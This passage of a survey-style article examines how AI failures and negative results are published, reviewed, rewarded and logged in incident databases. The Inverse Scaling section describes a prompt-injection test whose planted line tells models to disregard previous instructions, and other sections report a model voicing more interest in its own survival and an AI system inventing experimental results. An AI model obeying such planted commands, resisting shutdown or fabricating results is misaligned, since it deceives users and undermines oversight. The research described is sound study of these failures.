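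The third paper, by Ong (2025), used the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Social scientists have written about it so much that it appears many times in language models' training data. Ong found that the phrasing of the task led models to rely on assumptions about the game, and that they adapted poorly when those assumptions were wrong. Asking them to reason step by step did not fix this, but they reasoned well when the wording was neutral. Safety tests often put a model in an invented scenario and record its choices. Ong's result suggests that such tests partly measure the model's familiarity with the story, though one game is weak evidence for that.

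The safety count understates the usefulness of the volume, because several of the other papers deal with a problem that safety testing shares. They describe tests that made a method look better than it was:

- Rangel and Heinbaugh classified maps of connections in the brain, and their models stayed accurate after they had deleted all the connections.
- Cornell, Smirnov and colleagues predicted links in changing networks by favouring recent and popular contacts, and did as well as or better than the leading neural networks.
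- Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues studied CLIP, a widely used model that connects images with text. Much of its apparent ability to handle unfamiliar styles of picture came from having seen similar pictures in training.

Some of the 14 papers hardly describe failures, even though the workshop was for negative results. Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem proposed a way of estimating a neural network's uncertainty that performed about as well as existing methods, and they called the approach promising. Mitra, Romana and colleagues reported better results than earlier researchers at recognising emotion in speech.

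The 2026 workshop probably had a larger share of safety papers, judging by its call for papers, but ICLR's programme lists its 36 papers only by author. Stuart Russell and Mary Phuong, both known for AI safety work, are among the authors. The subjects still varied widely. ICLR's *Lost in Translation* (2026), one of the short talks, was about why leading models struggle with French.

### An AI-written paper gets through

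For the 2025 workshop, a team led by the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested whether an AI system could write an acceptable paper (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Scientist-v2*). The system proposed hypotheses, wrote and ran the code, and drafted whole manuscripts. The team picked three and submitted them with the agreement of the workshop's organisers and ICLR's leadership. Reviewers knew that a few of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

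One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it, as it had agreed beforehand. The paper reported a negative result. The system had added a penalty during training that was meant to help a network recombine things it had learned, but the penalty brought no consistent benefit. The team also reviewed the manuscript and found mistakes, including a famous network design credited to the wrong people. It judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

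This acceptance has limited significance. The reviewers turned down the other two papers, and the team estimates that workshops like this one accept 60 to 70% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at the main conferences. But a negative result may be the easiest kind of paper for a machine to produce, because the method doesn't have to work. A bug that stops a good idea from working also gives a null result, and a reviewer with a few pages to read and no time to rerun the code can't easily tell whether the idea or the code failed. Lee's proposed labels for failures would help only if somebody checked the experiments before labeling them.

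AI systems have become much better at research since early 2025, so checking for surface errors such as wrong citations is now a poor way to catch a careless paper. In the 2026 call, the organisers asked authors to include a paragraph on how they had used language models. They also required full papers to state a problem precisely, present a solution from earlier literature, report the outcome with error bars and computing budget, and investigate why the solution failed. The last requirement protects best against bugs, since a researcher who has to explain a failure will usually look for mistakes in the code. But the organisers also invited two-page papers that could omit some of these elements.

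### The negative-results type at NeurIPS

The main track of NeurIPS is harder to enter. Reviewers use the same form for every paper but interpret it according to the contribution type the authors picked. For the "Negative Results" type, NeurIPS tells reviewers that a disappointing experiment isn't enough. The paper must support its result with proofs, or with careful experiments guided by a conjecture about the cause. A failure isn't significant enough if it concerns something few people want.

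The guidelines illustrate the originality requirement with the fact that a linear classifier, which separates two categories with a straight line, cannot reproduce a curved boundary. This negative result is very important and can be proved rigorously, but NeurIPS would reject it because readers either know it already or would not be surprised by it. ICBINB gives its most surprising paper a prize, the "Entropic Award", but does not require papers to be surprising.

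NeurIPS names two papers as examples to follow. The first, by Kleinberg and colleagues, concerns risk scores such as those courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. People want such a score to be calibrated, so that among people in each group with a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend. They also want it to treat groups alike, so that the average score of people who go on to reoffend is the same in every group, as is the average score of people who don't.

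Kleinberg and colleagues proved that these demands almost always conflict, and the core of the proof takes only a few lines. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *y* the average score of those who do, and *x* the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to *p*, so

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*

which rearranges to

*x* / (1 − *y*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

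If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is the same, so *p* must be too. Now suppose half of one group reoffends and a fifth of the other. The right-hand side is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so only a perfect score, with *x* at 0 and *y* at 1, can meet all the demands. This follows from the algebra without any experiment, and better engineering can't change it, so a developer whose score is imperfect has to choose which demand to give up.

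The second paper to serve as a model is a 2016 study by Zhang and colleagues of why neural networks perform well on new data. They trained networks on images with randomly assigned labels, and the networks memorised the labels even though these had no real connection to the images. The same designs did well on new images when trained on real labels, so an inability to memorise could not explain their success.

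Both papers were famous long before NeurIPS created the type, and the second won a best-paper award at ICLR in 2017. They show what the organisers admire, but they are poor evidence that negative results need a separate type, or that it will admit work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. The researchers who would benefit are those with a solid, moderately interesting failure, and the guidelines seem to exclude most of them. Authors can't change a paper's type after submission, so those who doubt that reviewers will be surprised may find it safer to submit under "General".

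Much safety work may end up in another part of the conference. NeurIPS cites *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, by Gu and colleagues, as an example for its Evaluations and Datasets track. It acknowledges that the paper reports a negative result, but places it there because the paper is mainly about evaluation. A paper like *Know Thy Judge* would probably go in the same track. Counting only papers of the "Negative Results" type will therefore miss many of the failures that NeurIPS publishes.

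### Journals and replications

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with rolling submissions, has acceptance criteria better suited to ordinary negative results. Its reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. They are not supposed to reject a paper for lack of novelty or likely impact. An experiment showing that a popular method brings no gain can meet these criteria even if specialists already suspected this.

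Papers published in TMLR can also be presented at NeurIPS. In 2026 the conference invited 88 journal papers to be presented alongside the main track, 64 of them from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026). One was a paper on compressing language models, which had received a "J2C" (journal-to-conference) certification in June (TMLR, 2026). In principle, a plain negative result could reach NeurIPS the same way without being judged on whether it is surprising.

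There is little sign that many of the 64 papers report limitations. Only two titles contain the word "limitations", one about networks modelled on nerve cells and the other about a design for processing sequences. Titles are an unreliable guide, though, because authors tend to present a failure as a discovery. *Beyond Semantics*, for instance, is about how well models perform with meaningless intermediate reasoning text, which is a problem for anyone hoping to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

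Researchers who repeat a published safety experiment and don't find the reported effect can also avoid the surprise test by submitting to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. But a team whose new safeguard didn't work isn't replicating a published result, so it would have to try TMLR or a workshop.

### What citations miss

Citations, the obvious measure of whether anyone used these papers, are particularly bad at measuring the benefit that the founders had in mind. A researcher who drops an idea after hearing at ICBINB that it fails writes no paper about it, and so cites nothing. A workshop that prevented a hundred wasted projects could therefore have as few citations as one that nobody attended. Citations can also overstate influence, since researchers often mention a critique in passing and keep using the method it criticised.

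Records also contain more mundane errors. PMLR lists the paper by Wu and colleagues on cloud attacks as "Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs", but the abstract is about image classifiers and doesn't mention filter bubbles or polarization. The title seems to belong to a paper from two years earlier, since the computer science bibliography dblp lists a "Filter bubbles" paper by Tomo Lazovich in the 2023 proceedings, *4th ICBINB 2023, New Orleans, LA, USA* (2023). A security engineer searching titles for evidence on cloud attacks would miss the paper, and one who did find it might cite it under the wrong title.

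Paper counts have a different weakness, which is that they don't show whether researchers became more or less willing to report failures. The PMLR volumes shrank from 16 papers to 7 between 2020 and 2022 and then grew to 14, but the themes and the conference also changed, and authors could opt out. Measuring willingness would require asking the people whose failures never reached a venue.

### Why researchers keep null results to themselves

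For *The State of Null Results* (2025), the scientific publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers across the sciences about results that failed to confirm a hypothesis. Almost all (98%) saw value in such results. Among those who had obtained some, 68% had shared them in some form, such as at a conference or with colleagues, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal.

Most unpublished negative results never reach an editor or reviewer. Respondents worried that journals would reject null results and that publishing them might harm their reputation. If journals do reject them, researchers save time by not submitting. If the fear of rejection is exaggerated, a clear invitation might be enough to get researchers to submit, although ACL's invitation in 2010 brought in very little.

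The survey has limits as evidence about AI. People who care about null results were probably more likely to answer, which would inflate the 98%, and it is easy to approve of publishing failures in a survey, where doing so takes no effort. Machine-learning researchers also work under different conditions from biologists or psychologists. They can post a paper online without an editor's permission, and a failed experiment may have taken them an afternoon. Such a failure is easy to share, but also easy to forget because the researcher soon moves on to the next variant.

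## Experiments and contests: do reviewers, developers and testers respond to failures?

Researchers who withhold null results often expect reviewers to reject the work. Researchers in psychology and medicine have tested this directly by sending reviewers the same study with different results. Reviewers preferred the positive versions, although in medicine most still recommended the null one.

### The same study with different results

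In an early experiment, *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal to judge a short paper. It described an invented study of whether children lose interest in an activity once they are no longer rewarded for it. Critics of behaviourism thought they did, and most behaviourists denied it. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods, but the results varied. Some reviewers saw results that favoured rewards. For others, Mahoney swapped the data and labels of two curves on the graph, so that rewards appeared to do harm. Other reviewers received ambiguous results with one of two interpretations, or no results.

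He got 67 reviews back. These are the average scores, on a scale where 0 meant "poor" or "reject" and 6 meant "good" or "accept":

| Version of the paper | Methods | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour rewards | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Results go against rewards | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Mixed results, interpreted in favour of rewards | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixed results, interpreted against rewards | 2.7 | 1.4 |

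A typing error in the manuscript provided a second test. According to the text, the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw the welcome results noticed the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw the unwelcome ones.

Reviewers rated the paper with no results about as favorably as the one with results they liked. This supports Gencoglu and colleagues' proposal that reviewers should judge a study before anyone knows its results. But the groups were small, and individual reviewers disagreed widely. They expected their ratings of the methods to agree at 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03.

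In 2008 and 2009, Emerson, Warme and colleagues tested whether reviewers are biased against null results, which is a separate question from whether they dislike results that contradict their theories. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarised the trial for science editors. The team invented a medical study, planted errors in it, and wrote two versions that differed only in whether the treatment had an effect. Of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, 210 returned a review. Among those who reviewed the positive version, 97.3% recommended publishing it, compared with 80.0% for the null version. Reviewers also found about twice as many of the planted errors in the null version (0.85 on average, against 0.41) and gave its methods a lower score, although the methods sections were identical.

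The 17-point gap understates the effect on acceptance, because a paper usually needs more than one favourable review. If it needs two and the reviewers decide independently, the positive version is accepted 95% of the time and the null version 64%. The difference in error-spotting may matter more for safety, because reviewers apparently check less carefully when a study succeeds, which is when a mistake is most likely to mislead people.

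Other evidence suggests a smaller bias. In a later experiment, psychologists sent dummy submissions to conference reviewers. Earlier trials, including one from 1982 and the 2010 medical trial, had generally found larger effects, according to *Discover* magazine. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real medical manuscripts after submission. After the researchers adjusted for quality, the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive results, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with no bias or with almost double the odds. Authors may also have held back their weaker null results, in which case the ones editors saw were unusually good.

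So a well-run null study probably has a better chance of being published than people usually assume. Reviewers' bias alone seems too small to explain why so few researchers in the Springer Nature survey had submitted their null results to a journal.

### Human and AI reviewers in machine learning

There appears to be no equivalent trial in machine learning, which is surprising because the field often experiments on its own reviewers. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Shah, 2023) reports a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022 in which people rated reviews more highly when they were padded with useless text. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) describes an experiment on whether novice conference reviewers are biased against resubmitted papers. A similar experiment could test how reviewers treat null results.

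The closest evidence is about AI reviewers, which are already common. Lee mentions an analysis that flagged 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference in which a language model reviewed papers, answered rebuttals and made the final decision. Papers about model failures, bias and attacks kept getting low scores. To check whether these papers were simply worse, the researchers paired each one with a paper that proposed a new method and had received the same score from ICLR's human reviewers. On a 10-point scale, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored these papers an average of 0.48 points lower than the new-method papers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them 0.31 lower.

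Revising the papers barely helped. After five rounds of changes based on the AI reviews, GPT-5.5's average score for this group had fallen from 5.00 to 4.75, and a paper needed 6 for acceptance. Yet human reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several. Li and colleagues suspect that models mark down papers about harm because developers train them to give positive answers.

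The simulation also included papers written by an AI system, which predicted its experimental results without running the experiments. All three AI reviewers scored these papers higher than human papers on the same topics. Thirteen people with graduate training compared the 15 pairs with the biggest score gaps, without knowing who had written each paper. They preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%. AI reviewers would make publication bias worse if they preferred invented positive results to real negative ones.

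Even so, this is weaker evidence than the medical trial. Papers with the same human score can differ in many ways besides their subject, and a paper exposing a weakness in a model isn't always a negative result, since an attack that works is a success for the attacker. A proper test would change only the result. *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025) changed only the authors' names and affiliations in 8,910 evaluations of 330 economics papers. Three of the four models rated the same paper higher when it seemed to come from a prominent man or an elite university. Unlike a person, a model can review both versions of a paper without remembering the first, and it would take little work to vary the results instead of the names.

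### Showing past incidents to developers

The founders of incident databases wanted developers to look up past failures to avoid repeating them. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that instead shows developers these failures as they write a prompt, the instructions that turn a general language model into an application. Beside the prompt window, the tool displays the news articles in the AIID whose wording is closest to the prompt. It also uses a language model to suggest ways people might use the application, who could be affected and how it could hurt them.

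In a preliminary study with 10 Google employees, three of the four experts in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts, compared with none of the six non-experts.

The main study involved 42 Google employees, mostly software engineers and product managers. They first listed possible harms from an email summariser without help. Each then used one of three tools to think about a program for detecting toxic text: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on anticipating harm with a list of harm types. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. Comparing the first and last lists shows whether people had learned something they could use without the tool.

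People who used Farsight listed an average of 2.4 more harms afterwards than they had at the start. Those who used Farsight Lite listed 3.0 more, and those who used the guide listed 0.1 fewer. At the start, most people worked from technical faults, such as an inaccurate summary, but later more of them began with the people who might use the product or be affected by it.

The study did not find that the harms on the longer lists were more likely or more severe. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored every harm without knowing which tool its writer had used. Their agreement was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

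It is also doubtful that the incidents contributed much. The study tested the whole tool at once, and participants rated the incident panel lower than its other features. Some found the articles irrelevant, and others didn't want to stop and read them. People testing the toxicity detector often saw a report about bias in sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. Some realised that their own program could have the same bias, while others passed over the report. In the preliminary study, employees had rated a feed of the latest AI incidents lowest of 15 possible features.

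In 2023, Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari studied the use of the AIID in a university course on AI ethics. Students who explored the database said they better understood how common and serious AI harms are, and felt more urgency about building safe systems and holding developers accountable. The evidence is self-reported, and students in an AI ethics course are a receptive audience.

Neither study checked whether participants later changed a product at work. Some of the Google employees talked about adding human review or a way to appeal, and one said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth building, but the features were only exercises. The studies provide decent evidence that a tool drawing partly on incident records can raise awareness, but no evidence that it leads to changes in products. To test that, a company could show relevant incidents to a random half of its teams and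 compare what the two halves release a year later.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Contests go further by paying people to find failures. The most ambitious in AI research was probably the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022. Language models learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, and larger models with more training usually do better at almost everything. The organisers wanted tasks on which larger models did worse. Such a task might reveal a flaw in the training method, and developers couldn't expect the problem to disappear as models grew.

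*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest's rules. Entrants had to submit at least 300 test questions with answers, explain why the task mattered, and include a graph of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed. There were up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. The contest had two rounds, so entrants could use feedback from the first to improve their tasks for the second.

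The organisers took two precautions against false discoveries. They also tested entries on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants couldn't see, to weed out lucky results on GPT-3. And because anyone can produce inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong, they hired people to answer a sample of questions from each winning task. Their answers matched the official ones at least 98% of the time.

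The contest drew 99 entries, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. Eleven won third prizes, one more than planned, for a total of $55,000. Nobody won a larger prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly that the failure would have serious real-world consequences.

McKenzie and colleagues traced the winning tasks to four likely causes:

- Larger models relied too much on what they had memorised. Asked for a quote ending in "heavy" that began "Absence makes the heart grow", they were more likely to choose "fonder".
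- They copied human mistakes. The example was a logical argument that people often get wrong.
- They did an easier task that resembled the real one. Asked what a beagle is not, they chose "dog" over "pigeon", apparently because they had understood everything except the "not".
- They learned the wrong lesson from correct examples. One task asked whether it was wise to take a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. On average this loses $46.70, so the answer is no even if the gambler gets lucky. But in the ten examples before the question, every good bet had won and every bad one had lost, and larger models judged the bet by its outcome.

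The task most relevant to safety tested prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in text that a model is supposed to process. The model had to capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions in them. One sentence contained an instruction to disregard previous instructions and list the seven dwarves. The smallest models couldn't do the task and somewhat larger ones could, but beyond that, performance worsened because models that were better at following instructions also began to follow the planted command.

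### Trends that reversed

Some of these findings soon looked less permanent. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computing as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, performance kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Adding a single worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on the four tasks where it had kept falling.

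Their explanation is that many of the tasks contain a distraction. A small model answers roughly at random, a medium-sized model is capable enough to be misled by the distraction, and a large one can ignore it. They did not test this directly. A U-shaped curve also does not mean that a problem is solved, since PaLM's largest version often did no better than its smallest. McKenzie and colleagues objected to three of the six U-shaped labels for this reason.

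They also obtained some results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. For six tasks, it is possible to compare these with the PaLM trends that Wei and colleagues reported:

| Task | PaLM, as size increases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a valid logical argument | Falls, then rises | Near perfect |
| Judge a bet by its odds | Falls, then rises | Perfect |
| Do algebra after misleading examples | Rises | Near perfect |
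| Pick the fact that would help answer a question | Falls | Good |
| Break a repeating pattern when told to | Falls | Mixed |
| Change the ending of a famous quote | Falls, then rises (disputed) | Worse than guessing |

The PaLM trends were a poor guide to GPT-4's performance. GPT-4 did well on one of the tasks where PaLM was still declining, and failed one where PaLM had supposedly begun to recover. So the contest found real failures, but developers could not use it to predict which ones would last. McKenzie and colleagues similarly concluded from the reversals that a trend in smaller models may reverse in larger ones.

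### When models reason for longer

By 2025, developers were also improving models by letting them write out more reasoning before they answered. Ethan Perez, one of the prize's organisers, joined a team that looked for inverse scaling as reasoning got longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer reasoning did almost no harm on the old contest tasks, so the team wrote new ones.

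In the simplest task, a model had to say how many fruits it had, given, for example, an apple and an orange, when the question also contained irrelevant statistics or computer code. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer about questions with irrelevant statistics. DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. In a separate set of safety questions, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival when it reasoned for longer.

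The evidence that extra reasoning makes answers worse is much stronger for Claude Opus 4 than for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's sharp drop appeared when Gema and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. A model that is already confused may write more, so the long answers could be worse without length being the cause. When the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves, DeepSeek's drop disappeared, but Claude Opus 4 still got worse.

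Later researchers have found similar problems elsewhere. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that extra reasoning starts to hurt at about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) separates reasoning that only wastes time from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one, and documents the harmful kind in newer models, including some that handle images. But researchers quickly fixed at least one version of the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), published three months after the work on Claude, describes rewarding an audio model for the quality of its reasoning and penalising it for rambling. The model's accuracy then rose with longer reasoning, up to a peak of 77.1% at only 35 to 40 tokens.

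### Flaw reports at DEF CON

The Inverse Scaling Prize concerned a general tendency in language models, while the contest that McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues ran at DEF CON tested whether one product, OLMo, lived up to its documentation. A panel representing OLMo's safety programme decided whether each flaw report justified a change to the documentation, and paid for the reports that did.

The reports earned $37 each on average, whereas the Inverse Scaling Prize paid about $556 per entry. The hackers only had to show that one model fell short of one promise made about it, while the prize's entrants had to build a dataset and show a trend across several models.

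Judging the reports was a statistical problem. Suppose that, according to its documentation, a filter misses 5% of harmful requests, and a participant finds a type of request where 5 out of 20 get through. If the filter misses 5% of that type, a result at least that bad would happen by chance about once in 400 tests. But a participant who tests 100 types has a 23% chance of finding at least one such result, even if the filter misses only 5% of each type. With hundreds of people searching, some impressive reports could be flukes. A panel can guard against this by asking how many types the participant tried, or by repeating the test with new requests.

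McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues drew lessons mainly for the companies that receive such reports, about how to run the process, what a report should contain, and what staff they need to judge it. Changing the documentation in response to a report counts as uptake, which is more than the Farsight study could show. But this uptake is limited, because a corrected description warns users without making the model safer. The organisers had planted false claims, so the contest showed that outsiders can find such errors quickly, but not how many a normal company's documentation contains.

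### What a paid search adds

Both contests drew far more entries than ACL's 2010 call for papers about failures. Money probably helped, but entrants also knew exactly what to look for, had a standard format and didn't have to write a full paper. Nobody has tested these factors separately, and a negative-results workshop could copy all of them except the cash prizes.

Contests can also test ideas on systems that few researchers could use themselves. The prize's organisers tested every entrant's ideas on unreleased models from two leading companies, whereas a workshop depends on the systems its authors can access.

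On the other hand, a contest collects only the kinds of results it rewards. The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded tasks where larger models did worse, so entrants had no reason to submit the ones they tried where larger models did better. The organisers published the 11 winning datasets, but estimating how common inverse scaling is would also require the other 88 entries and all the tasks that people abandoned. The contest therefore had publication bias too, even though it was designed to find failures. It also wouldn't have given anyone a prize for a safeguard that didn't work or a promising idea that led nowhere, so contests can't replace workshops.

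Their findings can also go out of date quickly. The first version of the paper by Wei and colleagues appeared in November 2022, seven months before the organisers published their own account of the prize. Anyone who learned about the contest from the organisers' paper read about trends that had already begun to reverse. A conference that takes half a year to review a paper would have the same problem, and so would a database that listed the failures without recording which models had them.

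The test questions have stayed useful for longer than the results. The organisers released the datasets, so other researchers could rerun them on PaLM in 2022 and on reasoning models in 2025 and find out which failures had gone away. A developer reading a flaw report two years later can likewise check whether the flaw is still there, but only if the report includes the exact requests and the model version.

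## What incident databases contain and what they miss

Entries in an incident database mostly depend on what journalists found out, whereas contest entries usually come with test questions that other people can rerun. The number of entries in an incident database depends just as much on how the database turns articles into incidents.

### From article to incident

The AIID relies on people to send in articles and edit the entries. Mengesha and colleagues report that it had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across, but some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press.

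Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. The database has one entry for the whole scandal, but an editor could have made one for each family. Popular chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale, because even a rare mistake can affect thousands of users. The editors propose attaching later cases to the first as "variants" when the system, the cause and the harm are much the same.

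The OECD monitor starts from far more text. According to the OECD, Event Registry, the commercial service behind it, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups. The monitor uses a rolling four-day window, so it may record an article that appears more than four days after the others as a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues also found entries based on articles about general patterns rather than particular events.

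AIAAIC collects controversies as well as incidents. For example, it has an entry about scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions, which doesn't meet the OECD's definition of an incident (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). Agarwal and Nene counted 905 entries in AIAAIC in May 2024, compared with 657 in the AIID. The two databases shared only six data fields, which makes them hard to merge. AIAAIC recorded the country and economic sector of each incident, while the AIID recorded who was allegedly harmed.

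In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. On 19 September the newest entry on the AIID's home page was number 1697, but this is an identifier, so the true total may be a little lower. The OECD monitor grew from about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September to about 18,935 in November. That is about 23 new entries a day, while the AIID added fewer than two.

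### One attack under two sets of rules

On 1 October 2024 a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. Nearly two years later, on the eve of his trial for attempted murder, a Swiss newspaper reported that, according to the indictment, he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The AIID then added the stabbing as incident 1691. Its editors date incidents by when they happened, so the entry counts toward the total for 2024. An article about the verdict would go under the same number.

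The AIID would count this attack once, in 2024, but the OECD monitor could count it up to three times in 2026. Reporters had no reason to mention ChatGPT in October 2024, so the monitor's language models would have classed their stories as unrelated to AI. The first entry could appear only when the indictment was reported. A verdict more than four days later could become a second incident, and a feature article on chatbots and violence could become a third.

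The definitions also leave room for disagreement. The OECD requires that using an AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm, while the AIID requires only that a system be implicated. If the student would have carried out the same attack without ChatGPT, a strict editor could exclude the attack from either database.

Mengesha and colleagues measured how much such rules matter for one type of harm. They searched both databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged a user in the United States towards suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries in the AIID and 77 in the OECD monitor. Of the AIID's entries, six were about individual people, three described safety tests, and three were general reports, such as one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. After the researchers removed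 duplicates and general reports from the OECD's entries, only three individual cases remained, half as many as in the AIID.

### Whose harms get recorded

Agarwal and Nene found that seven submitters accounted for just over 70% of the AIID's 657 incidents in May 2024. Five of them were named individuals, who together supplied about half of the incidents. The other two were the label "Anonymous" (15%), which covers an unknown number of people, and AIAAIC (4%). Daniel Atherton, one of the five individuals, supplied 23% and is also an editor of the database, so his interests and reading habits could noticeably affect what it contains.

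The news sources are also concentrated. The *Guardian* was the most common, with 143 reports, followed by the *Verge* and the *New York Times*, and all of the top eight publish mainly in English. Tesla's systems appeared in the most incidents (39), ahead of Facebook's (36) and Google's (28). In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents were from the United States and 2.3% from India, which has about four times as many people. Some of this imbalance may be real, because AI companies released many of their products in the United States first, but neither database contains the usage figures needed to show how much.

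Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and disclose it. The report then has to be collected for the database and judged to fit its definition. Losses compound across the stages. If a type of harm has an 80% chance of passing each stage, about 26% of cases reach the database. For a type with a 50% chance, fewer than 2% do. The first type would look about 17 times as common as the second even if both happened equally often.

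A shocking chatbot answer that spreads on social media gets into an incident database easily. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. People who are refused credit may never learn why, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

Slow harms are especially hard to record because databases are organised around events. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It leaves out the OECD monitor because nobody reviews that database's entries by hand. Malicious use, mostly deepfakes, contributed to 198 of the incidents, while the resources needed to build and run the systems contributed to only three. A gradual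 loss of critical thinking among users would not appear, because it does not happen on a single day. Li and colleagues also expect the databases to miss students and employees who hide their use of AI, as well as faults that companies find in testing and have no duty to publish.

Most of these 499 incidents harmed people who were not using the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Velázquez and colleagues had found the opposite in 639 incidents covering all kinds of AI. Li and colleagues think the results differ because generative AI harms different people than other AI does. That is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to classify their incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method.

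### Harm to workers, and how severe it is

Job losses and working conditions are among the most debated effects of AI, but they are hard to find in these databases. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched the OECD monitor for incidents in the United States between January 2023 and August 2024 that affected workers, and found 600, based on 6,744 news reports. The AIID had no filter for effects on workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the results and judged that 57 were about harm to workers.

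The two figures measure different things. Ledford excluded speculation from the AIID results, whereas the OECD monitor had marked 35% of its 600 incidents as future threats. The share was 70% in arts and entertainment, while Hollywood strikes over AI were getting a lot of coverage. The OECD's "workers" label also included engineers under pressure to build AI systems.

The keywords were poor at identifying harm to workers. All six incidents containing "scheduling" involved such harm, but only 11 of the 33 containing "compensation" did, a word that journalists also use for consumer settlements. Ledford concluded that neither database was detailed or reliable enough to guide policy on protecting workers. Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because some harms are unlikely to make the news, such as when an employer buys new software and doesn't renew a clerk's contract.

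The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that rates the severity of each incident in the AIID. A language model reads the reports and gives the incident a score for each of 13 types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the lowest level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A low score may therefore mean that the harm was small or that the journalist didn't mention it. The scale also excludes effects that build up over many events, such as job losses.

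According to MIT, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is more reassuring if the experts agree closely. In the Farsight study, human raters hardly agreed about the severity of possible harms, although they were judging imagined events, which is probably harder. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a similar tool that writes a short justification for each decision, so that people can check it for mistakes. Such tools make it practical to classify every entry, but they can't recover facts missing from the article.

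### What developers worry about

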